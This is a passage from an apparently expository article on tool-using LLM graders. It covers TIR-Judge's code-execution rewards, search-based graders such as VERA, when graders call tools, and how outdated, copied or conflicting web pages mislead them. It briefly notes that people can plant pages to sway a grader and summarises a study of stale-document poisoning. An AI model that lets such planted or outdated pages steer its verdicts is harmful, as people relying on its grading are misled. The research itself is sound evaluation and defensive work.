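where the square bracket is 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. R_c is 1 if the verdict is right. R_t is 1 if every program runs without error and there are no more than three. R_f is 1 if the output has the required format and, for safety and general chat, if the grader ran no code at all. A wrong verdict therefore earns 0, a right verdict with some fault in the procedure earns 0.1, and a right verdict with a clean procedure earns 1.

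Training scores each attempt by subtracting the mean reward of all attempts at the same task and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose that out of eight attempts, four are wrong, one is right but includes a program that crashed, and three are right with no crash. The mean reward is 0.39 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so the right attempts with no crash score about +1.3, the right one with a crash −0.6 and the wrong ones −0.8. Training thus discourages a right verdict with a crashed program almost as strongly as a wrong verdict.

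Xu and colleagues trained on about 26,000 examples with known preferences. One version of the grader first imitated 10,000 successful attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, learned only from its own successes, and the two performed about equally well. The table compares TIR-Judge-Zero with graders of similar size that reason only in text. The figures are the percentage of pairs in which each grader picked the better answer:

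| Grader | Checkable instructions (IFEval) | Maths (MATH) | Programs (MBPP-Plus) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Knowledge (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, text only | 58.4 | 80.2 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-8B with Python, untrained | 60.8 | 85.2 | 54.3 | 56.0 | 64.1 |
| RRM-7B, trained, text only | 53.6 | 88.0 | 61.2 | 57.9 | 64.3 |
| RM-R1 7B, trained, text only | 53.0 | 91.2 | 60.5 | 62.6 | 64.9 |
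| TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | 80.8 | 94.0 | 68.8 | 58.5 | 66.0 |

TIR-Judge has a large lead on instructions that a program can check, a clear lead on programs, and a smaller lead in maths, where the trained text-only graders are already good. One of those graders beats it by four points on graduate science, and all five graders are within two points of each other on knowledge questions.

These graders were trained on different data, and TIR-Judge's training included instructions much like those in IFEval, so we can't tell from the table how much of the lead comes from Python. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the training on the same data with code execution switched off. The version with code was more accurate than the text-only version on reasoning and instruction following, but slightly worse on chat and safety.

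Giving a model Python without training it could lower its accuracy. When Qwen3-8B scored answers one at a time on IFBench, another test of instruction following, Python lowered its accuracy from 55.9% to 27.1%. Random scores would have given about 50%, so many runs probably ended without a usable score. Xu and colleagues say that untrained access either helped by less than one point or hurt. That is true of most of their results, but the 4-billion-parameter model gained more than five points on two test sets when it scored single answers.

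### Calculation and missing facts

Better grading from running code is not evidence that the grader has filled a knowledge gap. The grader already has the code and input that determine a simple program's output, so Python is only a more reliable way to do a calculation that the grader could in principle have done itself. Like longer reasoning, running code makes better use of the prompt and the trained weights without adding information. A search, by contrast, adds information from a page that someone else wrote.

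The lease question from the finance benchmark needs both search and code. Python can correctly divide $21,000 by 24 and multiply by nine, but the grader has to know how IFRS 16 treats a low-value lease to set up that calculation. If the grader wrongly believes the lease ran for the whole year, Python will return $10,500. An interpreter doesn't help with Mohammed Racim's birth date, because there is nothing to calculate.

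TIR-Judge's results on RewardBench 2, where the grader picks the best of several answers, show that a grader can be much better at judging maths answers than factual ones. The 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero scored 84.1% on maths, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 74.9% and GPT-4.1 at 65.2%. On factual questions it scored 64.8%, while the two larger models scored about 83%. Xu and colleagues emphasise that it reached 96% of Opus 4's average over five categories. That is true, but the average is a poor basis for choosing a grader to check facts.

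One result seems to contradict the distinction. On JudgeBench's knowledge questions, the 4-billion-parameter grader's score rose from 56.2% to 65.4% after the same kind of training. A code interpreter doesn't supply missing facts, so the training may have taught the grader to compare answers more carefully, or some of these questions may need calculation as well as recall. A test-set label such as "knowledge" is therefore a poor guide to what a grader was missing.

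The boundary is also unclear when the missing fact is about software. A grader can run a library function to check whether it sorts a list in place or returns a new one. The library is then a source of facts, like a web page. Interpreters and search engines can both supply information the grader lacked, and that is the property that matters.

### Searching to check reasoning about code

Grading code can require search as well as execution. In *Beyond Output Correctness*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) graded the reasoning that models write before they produce or assess code. This reasoning often includes claims about how a framework or a standard function behaves. Their grader, VERA, runs on GPT-4o mini and chooses which technical claims to check with a search tool. It scores the reasoning from 1 to 10, and a second model call lowers the score if the task was ambiguous and the reasoning ignored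 this.

They tested VERA on 732 pieces of reasoning that experts had labelled correct or incorrect. The figures are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The plain grader uses the same model:

| Task | Plain grader | VERA without search | VERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code (CoderEval) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Repairing repositories (SWE-bench) | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Summarising code | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
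| Detecting bugs | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

Search raised VERA's AUROC on all four tasks, by 0.08 on average. VERA's other features, such as its scoring guide and the ambiguity step, added about 0.09. The largest gain from search was on SWE-bench, but that set has only 21 correct examples, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Even with search, VERA's AUROC is only around 0.7, so it ranks a correct piece of reasoning below an incorrect one about three times in ten.

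Li and colleagues also examined 1,069 misjudgements by three earlier graders that had no search. GPT-5.2 assigned the causes, and a manual check of 65 cases confirmed 61. Of the errors attributed to missing outside evidence, 85% were wrong acceptances. Graders without an answer key also err towards accepting wrong answers.

### The tools in current graders

The survey by You and colleagues counts 60 uses of tools in 34 graders. Code execution accounts for 17 of them, so half of the graders can run code. The other common tool is search, either on the open web or in a fixed collection such as a set of legal documents. Less common tools include image models, theorem provers and programs that operate a graphical interface.

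Graders also differ in how they choose a tool. Some apply a fixed rule, such as sending every calculation to a solver. Others first reason from the prompt alone and search only if their evidence seems weak. More adaptive graders choose each check based on the previous result, or run their own tests to produce new evidence.

You et al. compared tool-using graders with text-only reasoning graders on three benchmarks and concluded that the tool-using graders have no uniform advantage. They rightly add that fixed pairs of answers don't isolate the contribution of tools. However, the comparison appears to misreport TIR-Judge 8B, listing it at 66.7% on JudgeBench, slightly below the best text-only grader of similar size at 67.7%. That row matches the results Xu et al. published for a 4-billion-parameter version scoring single answers. Their 8-billion-parameter version scored 72.0% when judging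 pairs, as the text-only graders did, and would have come first. The broader conclusion still holds, since the other tool-using graders mostly did worse than the text-only ones.

One of these is Themis, an early grader trained to use tools. You and colleagues measured it at 50% to 52% on the three benchmarks, and Findeis and colleagues had separately found 48.0% to 49.5% on theirs, so both found it at chance level. Findeis and colleagues say that errors in their own setup may have caused the low scores, and that Themis's code tool needs ready-made tests, which most datasets lack.

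### Noticing that a fact is missing

A grader that decides when to search can fail before it has read a single page. Let e be the share of answers it would misjudge without searching, and a its accuracy whenever it searches. It searches on a share d of the answers it would misjudge and, needlessly, on a share f of those it would judge correctly. Then

accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − f + f·a) + e·d·a

Suppose the grader is right 70% of the time without searching and 90% with it, and it searches on half of the answers it would misjudge and a fifth of the others. Its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.82, below the 0.90 it would get by searching every time. To beat 0.90 while still searching on a fifth of the others, it would have to search on about four-fifths of the answers it would misjudge. Needless tool use can also turn a right verdict into a wrong one, which may be what happened on the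 simple programming tasks, where the graders had little to gain from tools.

Findeis and colleagues found that their system fell back on the ordinary grader for only 0.2% of the competition programs, 0.3% of the GSM8K problems and 2.2% of the long factual texts. On general chat and safety questions, where the tools were mostly useless, it still ran them for 26% of pairs. These figures don't show that the model can detect gaps in its own knowledge, because the opening questions are about the type of text, and the fact checker then looks up every claim, whether or not the model already knows the answer. TIR-Judge's reward also depends on the type of task, since the researchers decided in advance that safety and chat need no code.

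EAVer searches only when it is unsure, which reduces the number of searches but works only if the grader is unsure when it is wrong. A grader that is confident in the wrong birth date for Racim would not search, and neither would one that still confirms an outdated answer, as the retrained models of Davidson and colleagues did.

Studies have directly measured how well models judge when to use a tool, but only in models that answer questions, not in graders. *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) compares, case by case, whether a model needed a tool with whether it thought it did. GPT-5.5 misjudged the need in both directions, making wasted calls and missing useful ones. On synthetic arithmetic, several models called the calculator for nearly every item, even where they didn't need it and the call made the result worse. They seem to have called it more because it was available than because they needed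 it. *ToolFailBench* (2026) also labels skipped and unnecessary calls separately, and scores how faithfully the answer uses what the tool returned. Evaluations of graders need the same separate counts, because a wrong verdict alone doesn't show whether the grader failed to search or misused what it found.

Some evidence suggests that graders call tools too often. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the pairs in RewardBench fell from 93.4% to 90.1% when it could run Python. Xu and colleagues attribute such declines to a limit on turns, which the model sometimes used up on tool calls before reaching a verdict.

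A grader can also misuse a result after a sensible call, as SAGE did when it misread accurate evidence. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) describes graders that trusted an empty result. Four graders had to decide whether a cited document was still in force, using the texts and a publisher's record of replacements. The researchers supplied the record, so the graders didn't have to decide whether to look it up. With a complete record, the graders did almost as well as a simple lookup. When the researchers removed entries, the graders caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they had from the texts alone, usually without comment. They had been told only that the record listed no replacement, which was true. When the record was labelled incomplete or unverified, three of the four graders returned most of the way to their text-only results, including the false alarms.

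## When the retrieved pages are wrong, irrelevant or in conflict

A grader can search at the right moment and still rely on the wrong page. Suppose an answer claims that the footballer Paul Pogba retired from international football because of President Macron's comments on Islamist terrorism. Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, searched Google for evidence on this claim and found a BBC page that contradicts it and a Mehr News Agency page that supports it. Mehr's headline nearly repeats the claim. Both pages are about the right man and event, so the grader has to decide which publisher to believe.

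### Five faults and the mistakes they cause

Some of these examples use Ada Holm, the invented botanist from the account of SAFE.

| Fault | Example | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Page about a namesake | The answer correctly calls Holm a botanist, and the search finds a painter with the same name | Wrong rejection |
| Outdated page | The answer follows the current treatment guideline, and the search finds the previous one | Wrong rejection, or wrong acceptance if the answer is outdated too |
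| Unreliable page that closely matches the query | Mehr's report that Pogba had quit | Wrong acceptance |
| Several pages copying one error | A museum misprints Holm's birth year, and three family-history sites copy it | Wrong rejection, or wrong acceptance if the answer repeats the misprint |
| Silence read as refutation | A page about Holm doesn't mention Iceland, and the grader concludes that she never worked there | Wrong rejection |

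A bad page usually causes a grader to reject a correct answer if it contradicts that answer, and to accept a mistaken answer if it agrees with it. Wrong acceptances may be common, because the model that wrote the answer learned from the same web. It may have learned a wrong birth year that many pages copied, and if its training ended before a guideline changed, it will give the old advice. People can also plant pages to influence a grader.

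### Why reliability is harder to judge than relevance

A grader can judge whether a page is relevant just by comparing it with the claim, but to judge whether it is reliable, the grader needs to know who runs the site, how often the site has been wrong and whether something newer has replaced the page. Few pages contain this information. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) found that models relied heavily on a page's relevance to the question and largely ignored features that people value, such as scientific references and a neutral tone.

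People also find reliability hard to judge. Ge and colleagues' annotators rated 95.8% of mainstream news sources as credible or neutral. Even Media Bias / Fact Check, a website where experts rate news sources, flagged only 30% of the misleading sources as unreliable. *Show Me the Work* (2025), which examines what fact-checkers need from automated tools, recommends that the tools weigh both relevance and reliability and explain both assessments.

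The programs that select passages for a grader have the same weakness. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected questions whose answers had changed between two versions of Wikipedia and compared two embedding models for finding passages. One model put the current passage in its top five for 73.1% of questions, compared with 70.2% for the other, but it also retrieved the outdated passage more often (55.1% compared with 52.9%). Both passages are about the same thing, so ranking by relevance does little to separate them.

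Including an answer's claim in the query can bias the search towards pages that agree with it. If an answer wrongly says that Ada Holm was born in 1871, a search for "Ada Holm born 1871" tends to find pages with the same mistake, while a search for "Ada Holm year of birth" doesn't favour either year. The first search may still find a correction, because an article that debunks a claim also repeats its words. Ge and colleagues turned each claim into a question before searching, such as "Did Nigeria have a population of 45 million at the time of independence?", but this question still contains the figure in doubt. FactForm avoids the problem by searching from the original question alone. Ge and colleagues did not compare query wordings, so the size of the effect is unknown.

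Models respond to the type of source if they can see it. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about fictional people, places and organisations. The tables differed in one value, such as a person's nationality. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much the probability of each answer changed. Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. Because the invented sources had no record of accuracy, these are preferences for types of source rather than judgments of reliability.

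Schuster and colleagues found that repeating information from the less credible source could make models switch to it. This is a danger when several sites copy the same error. Additional training reduced the effect by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original source preferences. A developer could also remove duplicate pages before grading, though reworded copies would be harder to detect.

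### Verdicts on conflicting pages

Ge and colleagues started with 3,180 claims from two fact-checking collections and kept the 611 for which GPT-4 found both a supporting and a refuting page among Google's top ten results. Of these, 486 were false and 125 were true. The models read the five most relevant paragraphs and judged whether the claim was true.

A model that rejected every claim would be right 79.5% of the time, and the best method reached only 80.7%, so accuracy alone is not very informative. But the published accuracy and F1 scores together imply how many verdicts were wrong in each direction, if every verdict was a yes or a no:

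| Method | Llama 3.1: false claims accepted | Llama 3.1: true claims rejected | Mistral: false claims accepted | Mistral: true claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the paragraphs and answer | 148 | 27 | 102 | 35 |
| Reason step by step first | 85 | 52 | 142 | 8 |
| Judge each paragraph separately and take the majority | 0 | 123 | 2 | 123 |
| Remove pages from low-rated sources | 147 | 27 | 101 | 35 |
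| Rank paragraphs partly by source rating | 167 | 30 | 111 | 41 |
| Show the source's rating with each paragraph | about 140 | about 25 | about 88 | about 35 |

Llama accepted 30% of the false claims and Mistral 21%. We can't tell how many of these mistakes the conflict caused, because the models never judged the same claims with only the reliable pages.

Ge and colleagues warn that a majority vote amplifies misinformation when misleading pages outnumber good ones, which would lead models to accept false claims. Both models accepted almost no false claims but rejected 123 of the 125 true ones. This is probably because many paragraphs didn't settle the claim, and the models answered no when they had to choose yes or no for each one. If so, they counted missing evidence as evidence against the claim, and those votes outnumbered the votes from the few paragraphs that contained the answer.

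Source ratings helped only a little. Removing low-rated pages prevented only one wrong acceptance per model, probably because the ratings cover too few of the misleading sources. Ranking paragraphs partly by rating increased both kinds of mistake, since a respected site may have nothing useful on the claim. Showing the rating with each paragraph worked best, preventing about 8 of Llama's wrong acceptances and 14 of Mistral's. When Ge and colleagues added machine-written descriptions of unrated sources, Llama's wrong acceptances fell to about 126. They write that source information raised Llama's F1 by 10 points, but their table shows no gain that large over the same prompt without it. With the plain prompt, F1 rose from 66.1 to at most 69.3.

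They also gave 20 claims to four researchers, who often answered "unsure". The researchers were right 49.5% of the time without source ratings and 50.3% with them. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to expect source ratings to help people much more than they help the model.

### Outdated pages

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) found in *ClashEval* that models often abandoned their own correct answer when a passage gave a false one, though less often when the false answer was far from the truth. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.2. An outdated page is nearly always plausible because it was once correct.

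*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 cases in which official guidance, law, software or platform rules had changed. For example, doctors used to routinely prescribe beta-blockers after a heart attack even to patients whose hearts still pumped normally. When a model answered a question correctly without a page, the researchers showed it an outdated page and checked whether its answer became wrong. With a neutral prompt, 30% of Llama's answers and 37% of Qwen's became wrong. The rates rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt told the models to follow the document. GPT-5.5 switched to a wrong answer on 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly, so knowing a subject well doesn't protect a model from outdated pages.

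These were question-answering tests, but a grader's prompt often contains a similar instruction to follow the evidence. If the retrieved page is outdated, that instruction could lead a grader to fail the current answer and pass the old one.

Allowing models to ignore the evidence may not be enough either. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) altered passages of EU law, for example by changing the date a rule took effect. Their prompt allowed models to disregard misleading passages, but the models still relied on them too much, and larger models did so more than smaller ones. Ahmed and colleagues, however, found no consistent effect of model size.

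In the experiments of Ouyang and colleagues, the larger model did better. They always supplied the current passage and added either six irrelevant passages or one outdated one. Every passage had a date, and the prompt gave the current date and told the model to prefer the newest information. These are the percentages of correct and wrong answers (in the rest, the model was unsure):

| Added to the current passage | Llama 3.1 70B: correct / wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / wrong | Qwen 2.5 7B: correct / wrong |
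|---|---|---|---|
| Six irrelevant passages | 92.6 / 4.6 | 86.9 / 6.0 | 74.9 / 4.6 |
| One outdated passage, most relevant first | 83.0 / 10.1 | 68.1 / 17.2 | 55.6 / 21.7 |
| One outdated passage, newest first | 90.1 / 6.2 | 71.3 / 15.8 | 42.1 / 34.3 |
| One outdated passage, oldest first | 75.1 / 14.0 | 63.7 / 19.2 | 70.0 / 8.5 |

One outdated passage did far more harm than six irrelevant ones, which fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that irrelevant documents did little damage when the right source was also present. The results on model size may conflict because the models had different passages to choose from. A larger model seems better at picking the current passage over an outdated one, but no better at rejecting an outdated or altered passage when it has no other.

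The table also shows that dates and instructions did not solve the problem. Putting the newest passage first helped Llama 70B but made Qwen much worse, so developers would have to test the order on their own grader. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a search engine that favours newer pages. It reduced the share of questions with an outdated document in the top five results from 88.4% to 49.5%, but it also reduced the share with a current one from 87.1% to 70.2%. Ahmed and colleagues tested a ranking method that combines relevance with dates and signs that a document has been replaced. It lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were reliable.

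A date has more effect if it marks when a rule stopped applying. For 50 of their cases, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid in one version and outdated in the other. With dates alone, the models rarely changed their answers. When the prompt stated when the document had stopped applying, Qwen 72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama 70B in 47 to 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved less. In practice, an old guideline usually doesn't contain its end date, so someone has to find the document that replaced it, and a grader that has the replacement can use it directly.

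### Pages on the subject that settle nothing

A page can be accurate and about the right person but still not settle the claim. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, tested how the open model Qwen 3.5 9B handles such pages. They used claims from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and allowed the model to answer "not enough information". The model checked each claim once against a small store of passages that annotators had selected as evidence and once against all of Wikipedia.

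On the 128 claims with evidence, it was right 101 times with the small store and 101 times with all of Wikipedia. On the 65 claims that annotators had labelled "not enough information", it was right 49 times with the small store and 14 times with all of Wikipedia. In 48 of the 51 errors it made on these claims with all of Wikipedia, its verdict was "supported" or "refuted".

The small store helps to explain the drop. For 39 of the 65 claims, it contained nothing on the subject, and the model correctly abstained on 38. For the other 26, it contained evidence about a related claim, and the model was right on only 11. The model apparently abstained for lack of evidence when the passages were about something else, but often didn't when they were about the same subject. Pavlíček and colleagues did not check whether the Wikipedia pages justified the extra verdicts. They also don't report "supported"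 and "refuted" verdicts separately, so we can't tell how often the model treated a lack of evidence as refutation.

Giving a grader permission to abstain doesn't ensure that it abstains on the right claims. Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered" to their contradictory tables, where abstaining was reasonable because the tables gave no grounds for choosing either value. OLMo-2 32B gave that option a probability of 0.2%, Qwen 2.5 7B 2.0% and Qwen 2.5 32B 59.4%. Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten newer models the same evidence for 215 claims that had a definite label. The models ended with "not enough information" on 8% to 38% of the claims, and larger models abstained no less often. Some of this caution may have been justified, because the researchers didn't check whether the evidence in this test was sufficient.

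### Requiring a passage for every verdict

A stricter remedy is to accept a verdict only if the grader can point to a passage that supports it. In Pavlíček and colleagues' system, the model marks each passage as supporting or refuting the claim and gives a confidence score. A program then changes the verdict to "not enough information" if no passage backs it with a confidence of at least 0.6. The system also requires the model to report conflicts between passages, and it runs a second check on claims about what someone said.

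With the small stores, which also covered 100 real-world claims from a collection called AVeriTeC, these rules changed 24 verdicts. Ten of those had been correct, and only five of the changes corrected a wrong verdict. Most of the harm came from the check on reported statements, which removed seven correct verdicts and corrected one. This check looked for reporting verbs and mistook "states" for one in the claim "35% of revenue goes to states". The rule requiring a supporting passage removed three correct verdicts and corrected one. With the full collections, the rules removed 20 correct verdicts and corrected six wrong ones.

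That rule could also be more useful if it corrected verdicts instead of only withholding them. One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found the sentence that contradicts this, marked it as refuting the claim and reasoned correctly, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. The program detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information", although a verdict based on the marked passage would have been correct. The ten models produced 27 such contradictions, and verdicts based on the marked passages would have been correct in 19 of them.

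More searching did not make up for poor evidence. Accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower with the full collections than with the small stores. An agent that chose its own searches used eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one, but recovered little or none of the loss. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points below a single search (interval −5.2 to +2.1).

### When longer reasoning crowds out the evidence

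Step-by-step reasoning had opposite effects on the two models in the table of conflicting pages. Llama accepted 63 fewer false claims but rejected 25 more true ones, while Mistral accepted 40 more false claims and rejected 27 fewer true ones. Reasoning seems to have changed how strict each model was more than how well it told good pages from bad. Sun and colleagues found that asking for an explanation makes models rely more on the supplied text, which helps when the text is right but does harm when the model's own knowledge is more accurate.

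A different problem arises if the model reasons at length before it searches. Yu, Kim and colleagues had three open reasoning models think for varying lengths before a single search (*Knowledge Integration Decay in Search-Augmented Reasoning of Large Language Models*, 2026). The longer the models had reasoned beforehand, the worse they answered, even though the search results always included every document needed for the answer.

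Yu and colleagues traced this in one model to attention, the weights that determine how much each part of a text influences the model's reading of another part. After long reasoning, the model drew more on its earlier thoughts and relatively less on the documents it was reading. A model that has already reasoned its way to an answer may therefore overlook a page that contradicts it.

One remedy is to place the retrieved documents both before and after the model's reasoning, so the model reads them once without seeing its earlier reasoning. This raised scores by up to 37.6 points over standard methods that combine reasoning and search.

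Simply cutting the reasoning would be a mistake. On questions that required an inference from several documents, the smallest model scored 68.6 when it alternated between reasoning and searching, and 38.6 with a standard single retrieval. Yu and colleagues tested models that answer questions, so their results don't prove that graders lose retrieved facts in the same way. But a grader that works out its own answer before searching is doing a similar task. Developers could easily test the remedy by repeating the search results at the start of the prompt and comparing the verdicts.
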